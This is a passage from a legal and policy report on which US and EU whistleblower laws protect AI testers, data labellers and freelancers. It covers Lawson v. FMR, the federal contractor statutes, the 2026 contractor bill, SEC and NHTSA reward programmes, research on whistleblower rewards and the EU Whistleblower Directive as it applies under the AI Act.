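Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies in the Fidelity group, which managed the Fidelity mutual funds under contract. The funds counted as public companies because they filed reports with the SEC, but like most mutual funds they had no employees. Lawson, a finance director, said that her employer had overstated the cost of running the funds. Zang, a portfolio manager, objected to what he saw as errors in a draft document for the SEC. Zang's employer dismissed him, and Lawson resigned after what she described as a series of reprisals. An appeals court threw out their claims, ruling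 that section 806 protected only a public company's own employees.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg, who wrote the main opinion, started with the text of the law. It says that no contractor may discharge an employee, which an ordinary reader would take to mean the contractor's own employee, because a contractor can rarely dismiss anyone else's. Fidelity's lawyers pointed to consultants whom companies hire to carry out layoffs, but Ginsburg saw no sign that Congress had been worried about them.

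Ginsburg also relied on the law's purpose and on the earlier statute it was modeled on. Congress passed the law soon after outside accountants and lawyers had helped conceal Enron's fraud or kept quiet about it for fear of losing the client. Fidelity's reading would have left the mutual-fund industry with almost no protected whistleblowers, because the funds themselves have almost no employees. Congress had also copied much of section 806 from AIR21, which the Labor Department already read as protecting contractors' employees. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result and the textual argument but would not rely on legislators' statements about their aims.

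Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Kennedy and Alito joined, thought the ruling made the law absurdly broad. The sentence that lists contractors also lists a public company's officers and employees, so she reasoned that if a contractor's employees can sue, people who work for those officers and employees can too. A babysitter dismissed for reporting that the family's teenage son committed fraud on the internet could sue if a parent worked at Walmart. An employee of a small firm that cleans a Starbucks could bring a federal case about a false invoice unrelated to Starbucks. She thought the section's headings, which refer to employees of publicly traded companies, were a better guide to what Congress wanted.

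Ginsburg replied that nobody had brought such a case in the law's first decade and that these claims were far from the one before the court. That answer is fair for babysitters but less so for contractors, since a public company may have thousands of suppliers whose staff see all kinds of misconduct. The majority discussed several ways to limit the rule, for instance to fraud connected with the contractor's work for the public company, but adopted none because Lawson and Zang would have qualified under any of them. The decision left lower courts to set the limits, and the AI whistleblower bills of 2025 and 2026 have raised the same problem again.

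### What the lower courts made of it

Lower courts soon answered part of Sotomayor's objection by reading *Lawson* narrowly. Leo Gibney worked for Evolution Marketing Research, a private firm with a contract to do research for Merck, a public drug company. He said that Evolution was overcharging Merck, and lost his job. In June 2014 a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim because Merck was the victim of the alleged fraud, and the court held that section 806 was aimed at fraud on shareholders, committed by a public company either directly or through its contractors. Several other trial courts have also required the reported fraud to be connected to the public company's duties to its investors.

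This limit decides most of the cases a data vendor's employee could bring. Suppose a US vendor labels data for Google, whose parent company is public. An employee who reports that the vendor bills Google for hours nobody worked is in Gibney's position and would probably lose. An employee who reports that the vendor keeps clients' files on an open server has found a security problem rather than a fraud on investors. An employee would have a much better claim after reporting that the vendor had helped Google invent test results that Google then gave to its shareholders, but few labellers would see evidence of that.

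Coverage also depends on whether the developer is a public company. Section 806 does not apply to a developer that has no registered securities and files no reports with the SEC, and serving such a developer does not make a data vendor a contractor of a public company. Once a developer registers shares for sale to the public, the law covers its own staff and its contractors' staff. Their protection therefore depends on how the developer raises money and has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

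Freelancers have a further problem, because section 806 protects "an employee" and they may not count as one. The Labor Department's regulations define the word broadly, as someone who works for a covered company or whose employment such a company could affect. A freelance tester could rely on that definition, but the company would argue that the statute means employees in the usual legal sense.

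### Employees of federal contractors

Two statutes protect whistleblowers employed by federal contractors. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers most other agencies. The defence law dates from 1986. In 2013 Congress extended it to subcontractors' employees and started a four-year trial of similar rules for civilian agencies. It made those rules permanent in 2016. Both statutes also protect employees of organisations that receive federal grants.

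These are the most useful existing federal laws for people who work on AI, because they cover reports of much more than fraud. They protect an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, gross waste of federal money, abuse of authority, a breach of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A tester in Brook Jackson's position who complained about how a company ran an evaluation under a federal contract would have a better chance under these laws than under the False Claims Act, because the complaint would not have to concern a false bill.

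The danger clause could matter even more because, on its face, it does not require the danger to arise from the federal contract. The employee in LawAI's biological-weapons example might therefore be protected if the developer also sold something to a federal agency. A developer would argue that a law about contractors cannot have been meant to cover its commercial products, and a court might agree.

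The statutes protect an employee who reports to a member or committee of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a federal official who oversees the contract, a law-enforcement agency or a court. They also protect a report inside the company to a manager or other employee responsible for dealing with misconduct, but not a report to a journalist. Contractors must tell their employees about these rights in writing, in the main language of the workforce.

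A complaint about retaliation goes first to the agency's inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct with some independence from the agency's management. The process runs as follows:

1. The employee complains to the inspector general within three years of the reprisal.
2. Unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to describe a violation or has already had a decision elsewhere, the inspector general investigates and reports within 180 days. The employee can agree to an extension of up to 180 more.
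3. The head of the agency has 30 days to decide. They can order the contractor to reinstate the employee, pay compensation including back pay, and cover legal costs.
4. If the agency refuses or does not act in time, the employee can sue in a federal court within two years and ask for a jury.

The investigation costs the employee nothing, which helps someone on a data worker's pay who could not find a lawyer. But the agency that decides the case also bought the contractor's product, and may be reluctant to find that the product was bad. The employee's right to go to court afterwards reduces that risk, but it involves a long wait.

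Several AI developers now sell to the government. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August OpenAI offered ChatGPT to civilian agencies for $1 per agency for a year. A $1 sale would produce almost no damages under the False Claims Act, but section 4712 sets no minimum price. The defence agreement was legally an "other transaction", an arrangement that avoids most procurement rules. A company could argue that it is not a "contractor" under such an agreement, and section 4701 does not clearly rule that out.

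Section 4712 covers data vendors that hold a federal contract or work on one as a subcontractor. In the earlier example, where a vendor secretly used a chatbot to label satellite images, an employee who reported this to the agency's contract manager could use section 4712, but a freelancer on the same project could not. The False Claims Act would still cover the freelancer, but not for reporting a danger that involved no fraud.

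### The bill of 2026

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026 (S. 4631), a bipartisan bill before Congress, would close part of that gap. The Senate's text, in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "employee" in both statutes with "protected individual", a term that covers contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients as well as their employees. It also covers people who perform personal services for the government under contract, and former employees who made their report before they left.

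A freelancer who tests a model under a federal contract could then argue that they are a subcontractor. This argument is promising but uncertain, because the bill does not define "subcontractor" and platforms may say that their freelancers are only users of a website. An outside evaluator with a federal contract could complain about retaliation against the whole organisation, as Ganz and Koch propose, but an evaluator without federal money would gain nothing from the bill.

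The two statutes currently protect disclosures. The bill would also protect a person who refuses an order to break a law, rule or regulation related to the contract. A data worker who lost work for refusing to invent labels would have a claim, even without having reported anyone, if the project was for a federal agency and the order was illegal. An order that broke only the vendor's own quality guidelines would not be enough.

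Current law forbids a contractor from retaliating against an employee at an official's request, unless the official gave a binding order and had authority to do so. The bill would also remove this exception by stating that no executive-branch official has authority to request a reprisal, and it would let the agency propose discipline for an official who requests one. This would help an employee of an AI company whose federal customer found their criticism embarrassing. It would not apply when a private developer puts the same pressure on its data vendor.

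Finally, the bill would prevent companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these claims out of court. Under existing law, an employee cannot waive the "rights and remedies" it provides. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit nevertheless sent a claim against Intratek Computer, a contractor for the Department of Veterans Affairs, to private arbitration. The bill adds the word "forum" and names arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. Since data vendors and platforms often require such agreements, this change may matter as much to their workers as the wider definition.

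The Senate has passed these changes twice. The first bill, S. 874, dates from March 2025 and passed on 29 April 2026. It reached the House on 4 May and went no further, according to Congress Docket. On 21 May the Senate passed S. 4631 by unanimous consent. Based on Bill Sponsor's text of the first bill, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, the two seem to differ only in the year in the title and one paragraph number. S. 874 would have replaced paragraph 7 of a subsection in the defence statute, while S. 4631 would replace paragraph 8. The second bill therefore looks like a correction of a drafting error.

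The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. Representative Burlison, who presented it, cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection discouraged contractors from coming forward (Congressional Record, 20 July 2026). No one opposed the bill in the debate. The existing statutes exempt work for the intelligence agencies, an exemption that the Senate's bill would abolish and the House's would keep. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* confirms that the House bill leaves out intelligence contractors. People who label surveillance images or test models for an intelligence agency would therefore benefit only from the Senate's version.

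The House took up S. 4631 itself on 30 November, in amended form and under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). The amendment may well restore the exemption for intelligence work, since the House chose in July to keep it. After a short debate, the chair declared the ayes had won the voice vote. Representative Grothman, who had presented the bill, objected that too few members were present, and the chair postponed the decision, as Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports. Members often use this objection to get a recorded vote, so it does not suggest the bill was in trouble.

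No result of that vote had been reported by 5 December. If the House approves an amended bill, the Senate must accept the changes before the bill can go to the president. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Which AI workers these laws reach

The table applies the fraud and contracting laws to the six imaginary workers introduced at the start. The nuclear and aviation laws would help them only if their work were for one of those industries.

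| Worker | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Sections 4701 and 4712 today | If S. 4631 became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance tester whom a US developer hires directly | Doubtful, because the tester is not clearly an "employee" | No | Possibly, if the testing is part of a federal contract |
| Employee of an outside evaluator with no paid contract | Doubtful, because the evaluator may not be a "contractor" | Only if the evaluator has a federal contract or grant of its own | The same, but the evaluator could also complain as an organisation |
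| Employee of a US data vendor | Yes, if the client is a public company and the report concerns fraud on its shareholders | Yes, if the vendor is working on a federal contract | Yes, with a right to refuse illegal orders and no forced arbitration |
| US freelancer on a labelling platform | Doubtful, for the same reason as the tester | No | Possibly, if the labels are for a federal contract |
| Employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi | Very unlikely, because courts have mostly refused to apply the law to work abroad | Doubtful, even on a federal contract | Still doubtful |
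| Freelancer in the Philippines, two subcontracts away | Very unlikely | No | Doubtful, even if the labels are for a federal contract |

The vendor's employee does best, but all three answers in that row depend on who the client is. An employee who reported the open server to a federal agency could claim protection under section 4712 if the agency was a client and its contract required secure storage. If every client was a private AI company, neither law would help.

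A developer's own federal contract may not bring its vendors' employees under the federal contracting laws. A vendor is plainly a subcontractor if it labels images for a model that the developer is building for the army. That is much harder to argue if the vendor's labels went into a general-purpose chatbot that the developer trained for the commercial market and later also sold to an agency. The developer's employees could then use the federal contracting laws, but the vendor's employees, who had worked on the same model, could not and would have to look to state law.

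## Paid tips to US agencies since 2010, and whether they work

Several US agencies run programmes that pay people for information. Informants do not have to sue, as relators do, and most programmes do not require them to be employees. Congress set the pattern in 2010 with a programme for tips about securities fraud. A later programme, for tips about unsafe cars, is the closest existing model for paying people who report unsafe AI.

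### What the SEC pays for

The SEC received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud for years before it collapsed in 2008. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered the agency to pay for useful tips. To be paid, an informant must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the award is 10 to 30% of what the agency collects, and all informants in a case share it.

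Information is original if it comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. It is voluntary only if the informant comes forward before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. Telling a journalist does not count as coming forward. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about suspected foreign bribery but took the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way.

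Only an individual can claim an award, so a union or an evaluation company cannot, although either could bring a qui tam suit. The individual can be a contractor, a competitor's employee or someone with no connection to the company, and does not have to be American. In the year to September 2025, the largest numbers of foreign tips came from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China.

The rules exclude officials of foreign governments and, in most cases, a company's lawyers and auditors from awards. People whose main job is compliance, including the staff of outside firms that do such work, must usually report the problem inside the company and wait 120 days to qualify. If a developer hires an evaluator to check that it is obeying the law, the evaluator's staff might fall under this restriction. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a different job, but the line between the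 two is unclear.

An informant who has a lawyer can file with the SEC anonymously, and has to give their name only before the SEC pays them an award. That would suit a labeller who is afraid of losing work. Few data workers can afford a lawyer, though some law firms take these cases for a share of the award.

Suppose a private AI developer tells investors that outside testers found no dangerous abilities in its model. A freelance tester sends the SEC messages showing that the company deleted the worst results. The SEC can act because the law against securities fraud also covers private companies that sell shares. It fines the developer $20 million and collects $15 million. Since 2020 the SEC has presumed that an informant should get the full 30% of the money collected if that is $5 million or less, so the tester would probably receive $4.5 million. The presumption does not apply to someone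 who took part in the wrongdoing, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with the company's own reporting system.

The tester would receive nothing if the fine were $900,000. The developer would not be fined if it had told its investors the truth about the model's dangerous abilities and released it anyway, because securities law protects investors and not the public.

Payment is also slow. When a case ends, the SEC publishes a notice, and informants have 90 days to apply. Staff recommend a decision, the applicant may contest it, and the commission then issues a final order. Even a successful applicant may go unpaid if the wrongdoer cannot pay. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited an informant with saving its staff significant time but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

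### Contracts that discourage reports

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone from impeding a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule is not limited to employees, so a platform that used an NDA to stop a freelancer from writing to the SEC could violate it.

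In 2015, in the first case under the rule, the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had carried out the threat, but considered the wording itself a violation. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients. That year whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff.

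This rule is stronger protection than the prospect that a court might refuse to enforce an NDA, because the SEC can punish a company for the wording alone. But workers depend on the SEC to enforce it. The agency has emphasized such cases less under the current administration, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise. The firm still tells clients to check their agreements with employees and contractors, because a later administration could pursue old violations.

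### Digital Realty v. Somers

The Dodd-Frank Act also lets whistleblowers sue an employer for retaliation. They can go directly to federal court, usually have six years to sue, and can recover double back pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides only ordinary back pay and sets a much shorter deadline.

Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres, dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. He had not contacted the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The SEC's rules had protected people who reported only to a manager, but the Court held that the Act's definition excluded them.

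Many companies tell their staff to raise a concern with a manager first. Dodd-Frank now gives someone who does this no protection until they also tell the SEC. At a public company, they can still use Sarbanes-Oxley if they act quickly, but at a private AI developer they may have protection under neither law.

The right to sue also covers a narrower group than the right to an award. It applies to retaliation by an "employer", so it is unclear whether it protects freelancers. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a compliance officer at Siemens's Chinese subsidiary because the events took place abroad. The SEC could therefore pay a freelancer in the Philippines millions of dollars for a tip, but if the tip led to nothing, the Act would not help that person recover lost work.

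### Awards since 2025

The SEC's awards fell sharply after 2023 and have partly recovered.

| Year to September | Total awarded | Number of awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, so that year is a poor baseline. The fall in 2025 is harder to dismiss. According to the law firm Outten Golden (2026), it coincided with a 17% cut in the SEC's staff and a change in the agency's priorities. The SEC turned down 275 applicants that year, and only about one in seven of those who received a final decision succeeded. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it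 decided from October to December 2025.

Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thinks the agency is still stingy with awards but continues to support the programme. Smoak's firm represents whistleblowers and has an interest in larger awards. Dodd-Frank's other main programme, at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has been generous. Fuson (2026), in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, reports a September total that matches the SEC's for the whole year. In November the CFTC gave another 14 people more than $11 million, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

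Awards come years after the tip, so the current figures mostly reflect old cases. The prospects of people who report now depend on how many cases the SEC is bringing. It brought 22% fewer in the year to September 2026 than in the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 cases, with about $1.1 billion in penalties and repayments. Even if tips had led to every case and the SEC collected all the money, awards could total no more than about $330 million, or 30% of that sum.

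In early 2025 the SEC set up a unit for fraud involving new technologies, including AI. By March 2026 the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Debevoise. Anyone who hopes for an award for reporting an AI company's false statements therefore has very little precedent to rely on.

### A reward for reporting unsafe cars

Congress created a whistleblower reward programme for vehicle safety in 2015, after General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a deadly ignition fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs it. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* states that any employee or contractor of a vehicle manufacturer, part supplier or dealership may be a whistleblower. The award is 10 to 30% of what the agency collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million.

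The information must concern a defect, a violation of a safety standard or a failure to report a problem, and it must involve a likely risk of death or serious injury. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, the informant must have tried it first unless an exception applies, for instance because they reasonably expect retaliation anyway.

Rewards for vehicle safety warnings are possible because the Vehicle Safety Act places a general duty on manufacturers. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles, even if no technical standard mentions that kind of defect. If the manufacturer hides the defect, NHTSA can fine it and pay the informant from the fine. No federal law puts a similar general duty on AI developers. If one did, the employee in LawAI's biological-weapons example could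 in principle earn a reward.

NHTSA lists one award, to Kim Gwang-ho, who had worked for Hyundai in South Korea for 26 years, most recently on its quality strategy team. In 2016 he reported that the company was failing to deal with a design flaw in its Theta II engines (Claims Journal, 2021). The flaw made engines seize and catch fire (Axios, *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower*, 2021). Hyundai dismissed Kim in 2016 and accused him of leaking trade secrets.

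In November 2020 Hyundai and its sister company Kia accepted penalties of $210 million after NHTSA concluded that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and given it inaccurate information about the defects. The government received $81 million in cash, and the rest consisted of deferred penalties and money the companies had to spend on safety. A year later NHTSA gave Kim $24.3 million, or 30% of the cash, the maximum the law allows.

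Kim's case shows that a reward can make reporting worthwhile for someone not covered by American employment law. He told Reuters, in an interview that Rappler carried, that the payment he expected from the United States "outweighed the sacrifice" he had to make in South Korea. But he waited five years without knowing whether he would be paid, which may be easier for a senior engineer than for a labeller on $15 an hour. NHTSA's programme has made only one award in its history, too few to establish that it makes cars safer. The agency did not issue final rules until December 2024, and the delay may have discouraged other people from coming forward.

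The programme already covers some AI work, because carmakers train driving software on labelled images of roads. A freelancer whom a carmaker hires directly to label these images is a contractor, and could claim a reward for reporting, for example, that the company knew its software failed to recognise pedestrians at night. A data vendor's employee has a weaker claim, because even if the vendor is the carmaker's contractor, the employee is not, and a firm that supplies only labels may not count as a part supplier. An AI law modelled on this one would have to mention contractors' employees explicitly to cover them.

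The same Act's ban on retaliation covers fewer people than its reward, since it protects only "an employee". A carmaker could stop sending work to a freelancer who reported it, and the Act would offer the freelancer only the chance of an award.

### Smaller payments from the Justice Department

Since 2024, the Justice Department has run a programme that rewards tips about corporate crime. According to the ABA Journal's *DOJ launches corporate whistleblower awards program*, it offers up to 30% of the first $100 million that a company forfeits and 5% of further proceeds. Forfeiture usually comes at the end of a case, so informants face the same long wait.

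On 20 October 2026 the department started a second programme, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays much less but much sooner. An informant can receive $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges (Justice Department, 2026). The payment does not depend on a large fine, and the informant can still seek a bigger award elsewhere if the case later produces one. The department argues that people will report earlier if they have a better idea of how much they will get and when.

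The programme has $25 million, according to Viviani's *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (2026). If the whole sum went on these payments, it would cover about 830 to 2,500 of them. The payments are discretionary. According to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026), President Trump instead described an uncapped payment of 1%, which is not in the published rules.

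The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) covers health-care fraud and fraud against programmes or benefits run by eight federal bodies, including the Department of War. It gives priority to subjects such as hospices and day care. Informants must provide original information in writing, cooperate fully and not have taken an active part in the fraud. A freelancer who could prove that a vendor was faking labels on a military project might qualify, if prosecutors were willing to bring charges.

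The payment would replace five to sixteen months' income for the median worker in the Communications Workers of America survey, but it would hardly influence a senior engineer with millions of dollars in shares. A programme for the AI industry might need both kinds of payment, because the people who see faked labels have much less money to lose than the people who see hidden test results.

### What studies of rewards have found

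The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

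The evidence on payment comes from a study by economists comparing industries. In health care, where insiders can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. The prospect of payment is a plausible reason for the difference, but the sample contained few health-care cases, and health care differs from other industries in many ways. The study also covered only frauds that had been discovered. In 2024, the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

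Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the effect of larger payments more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using Justice Department records of False Claims Act suits. When whistleblowers could expect more money, they filed more suits, the government investigated the suits for longer, and a greater share ended with the government joining the case or with a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, that share should have fallen.

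*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) is probably the best evidence that the SEC's programme works. Before 2010, some states already had laws that paid people for exposing fraud against state pension funds, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for companies in which those funds held shares. Compared with those companies, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22% at companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to paid informants. However, the two groups may have differed in ways that the study could not measure.

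All of these studies concern fraud. Another study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), is closer to AI safety because it covers complaints about dangerous workplaces. Employees filed more of them when their state raised unemployment benefits. They weren't paid to report, but losing their job would now cost them less. For a safety problem that produces no fine, a guaranteed income after dismissal may therefore encourage some of the reporting that a reward would.

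Money could also weaken a person's sense of duty. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 employees hypothetical cases of misconduct. When the misconduct seemed seriously wrong, people were willing to report it without payment, and a small reward could make them less willing than no reward. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment with real money by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, found no substantial effect of this kind, and rewards clearly increased reporting. Neither study put participants' careers at stake. Still, the first result is a reason to be careful with small payments for reports about dangers to life, which many people would make anyway.

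### False tips

*The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement*, an essay on Schneier on Security, compares the programme to the Roman practice of selling the right to collect taxes. It objects that informants can file weak claims for free, while the SEC must spend time on them. Companies could file tips against competitors, and AI could produce tips in bulk. It also notes that one law practice had won about 20% of all SEC awards by 2022, so the agency may come to rely on a few firms to choose its cases.

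The number of tips supports part of this. The SEC received just over 3,000 in 2012 and about 27,000 in 2025. But two people sent roughly 12,000 of the 2025 tips, and staff can presumably recognise those quickly. The agency can also permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. That deters baseless claims on other people's cases but does little about large numbers of first tips. The Justice Department's 2024 programme has received fewer tips, with 30 to 60 submissions a week, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

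If rewards deter fraud, as Berger and Lee found, there should be less of it to punish, so the essay's claim that the programme has not increased the number of enforcement cases is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The volume of tips is a more serious problem for AI, because an agency would need scarce technical staff to tell a real warning about a model from a convincing false one.

### Reports that bypass the company

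Companies worry that rewards tempt employees to go straight to the government before managers have a chance to fix a problem. To counter this, the SEC may increase the award of someone who reported internally first. It also treats a tip as received on the date of the internal report if the informant contacts the SEC within 120 days. According to the SEC's earlier annual reports, about three-quarters or more of the employees who received awards had first raised the matter inside their company. Award recipients may differ from other informants, but the figure suggests that most insiders do not keep quiet at work to protect a possible award.

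*Digital Realty*, by contrast, makes it safer to report to the SEC early. The Justice Department's 2024 programme encourages early reports too. A company can usually avoid prosecution if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, but an informant is paid only for what the government does not already know. Debevoise expects some employees to go to the department first for this reason. After the department announced quicker payments, experts said in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* that companies would feel pressure to hurry their investigations, which could backfire.

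A data vendor worker's internal report may never reach the AI developer that can fix the problem, because the vendor has a commercial reason to keep bad news from its client. A rule that requires informants to try internal channels first, like the one for car safety, would need to let them use the developer's channel as well as the vendor's.

### Waiting for the harm to grow

An award that rises with the penalty gives an informant a reason to let the wrongdoing continue. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025, when it made 48 awards. Delay is therefore a problem, although the figures do not show whether those informants were waiting for a larger award or were afraid. An informant who waits also risks losing the entire award to someone who reports first.

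When someone reports fraud late, investors usually lose more money, though the SEC may recover some of it. A late report about a dangerous model could lead to deaths, and the penalty would come only afterwards. A fixed payment early in a case, like the Justice Department's, removes most of a whistleblower's reason to wait, but only where prosecutors can bring charges.

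## European protection for suppliers' workers, 2019 to 2026

The European Union does not pay whistleblowers, but it protects more of them from retaliation than US federal law does. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, covers freelancers, volunteers and the staff of suppliers and subcontractors. It required member states to pass national laws meeting its minimum standards by 17 December 2021. Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has also applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom left the EU before the 2021 deadline and still relies on a law from the 1990s, which covers fewer people than the Directive but more kinds of danger.

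### Freelancers, suppliers' staff and their helpers

Article 4 of the Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work. It lists employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. A freelance tester in Lisbon would count as self-employed, and a labeller on the staff of a vendor in Warsaw works under the direction of a supplier, so neither would have to prove that they were really an employee of the AI company.

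A person may report a breach in their own organisation or in another one with which they are or were "in contact" through their work. A vendor's employee can therefore report the developer. The text does not make clear whether a labeller two subcontracts away, who knows the developer only as "the client", is in contact with it, though a court might accept that supplying the developer with labels every day is enough.

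The Directive also extends some protection to colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, to "facilitators", who help someone make a report, and to any organisation that the whistleblower owns or works for. If an evaluator's employee reports a developer and the developer cuts off the evaluator's access in response, the evaluator may have a claim of its own. But the report must come from an individual, so the Directive does not protect an evaluator that reports in its own name. Ganz and Koch would avoid this gap by protecting "persons" rather than only individuals.

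Facilitators must also be human beings, so support organisations do not qualify, as Koivula and Koch point out in a guide to the Directive and the AI Act. A union official who helped a labeller write a report might be protected even if the union was not. Member states may exceed the Directive's minimum, and French law also covers non-profit organisations that act as facilitators.

### Lost contracts and the burden of proof

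The Directive's list of forbidden reprisals fits freelance work much better than those in most American statutes. It includes cancelling a contract for goods or services, failing to renew a temporary contract, blacklisting, and causing "loss of business and loss of income". An omission can also be retaliation, so a platform that stops sending tasks to someone who made a report may be breaking the law.

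Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a whistleblower has to establish in court that they made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove that they had "duly justified grounds". Under the American contributing-factor test, the worker must first show that the report contributed to the harm. The Directive's presumption has no time limit, while the one in California's SB 497 applies only to harm within 90 days of the report.

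Suppose Katya, the Mercor contractor whose project stopped after two days, had worked in the EU and reported a breach on her first day. She would only have to show that she made the report and then lost the work. The platform could probably defend itself by proving that the client had ended the project for everyone. That defense would be harder if she were the only contractor who lost work.

A whistleblower does not break an NDA by making a report if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. The same exemption covers trade secrets, copyright and defamation. It does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking, committed to get the information. No contract, including an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute, can waive or limit these rights. Member states must provide full compensation and free, independent advice, but legal aid for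 most domestic lawsuits depends on national law.

### Where to report, and when to go public

Private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. The Directive requires companies to open the channel to their own workers, but only permits them to open it to freelancers and suppliers' staff. A vendor's employee therefore has no right under the Directive to use the developer's channel.

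A vendor's employee can report directly to a public authority without first telling the vendor. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days and respond within three months, or six in justified cases. Each member state decides whether authorities and companies have to accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously keeps the Directive's protection if their identity later comes out.

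The Directive also protects whistleblowers who go to the press or the public in any of three situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible.
- They reasonably believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence, or that reporting to it would expose them to retaliation.

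A tester who learned that a developer would release a dangerous model the next morning without the legally required risk assessment could have grounds to call a newspaper at once, but might later have to defend that judgement in court. Koivula and Koch note that member states have written this right to go to the press into law differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

### How the AI Act changed what people can report

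The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection, public health and personal data. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. The original list predates the AI Act, so Article 87 of the Act provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*.

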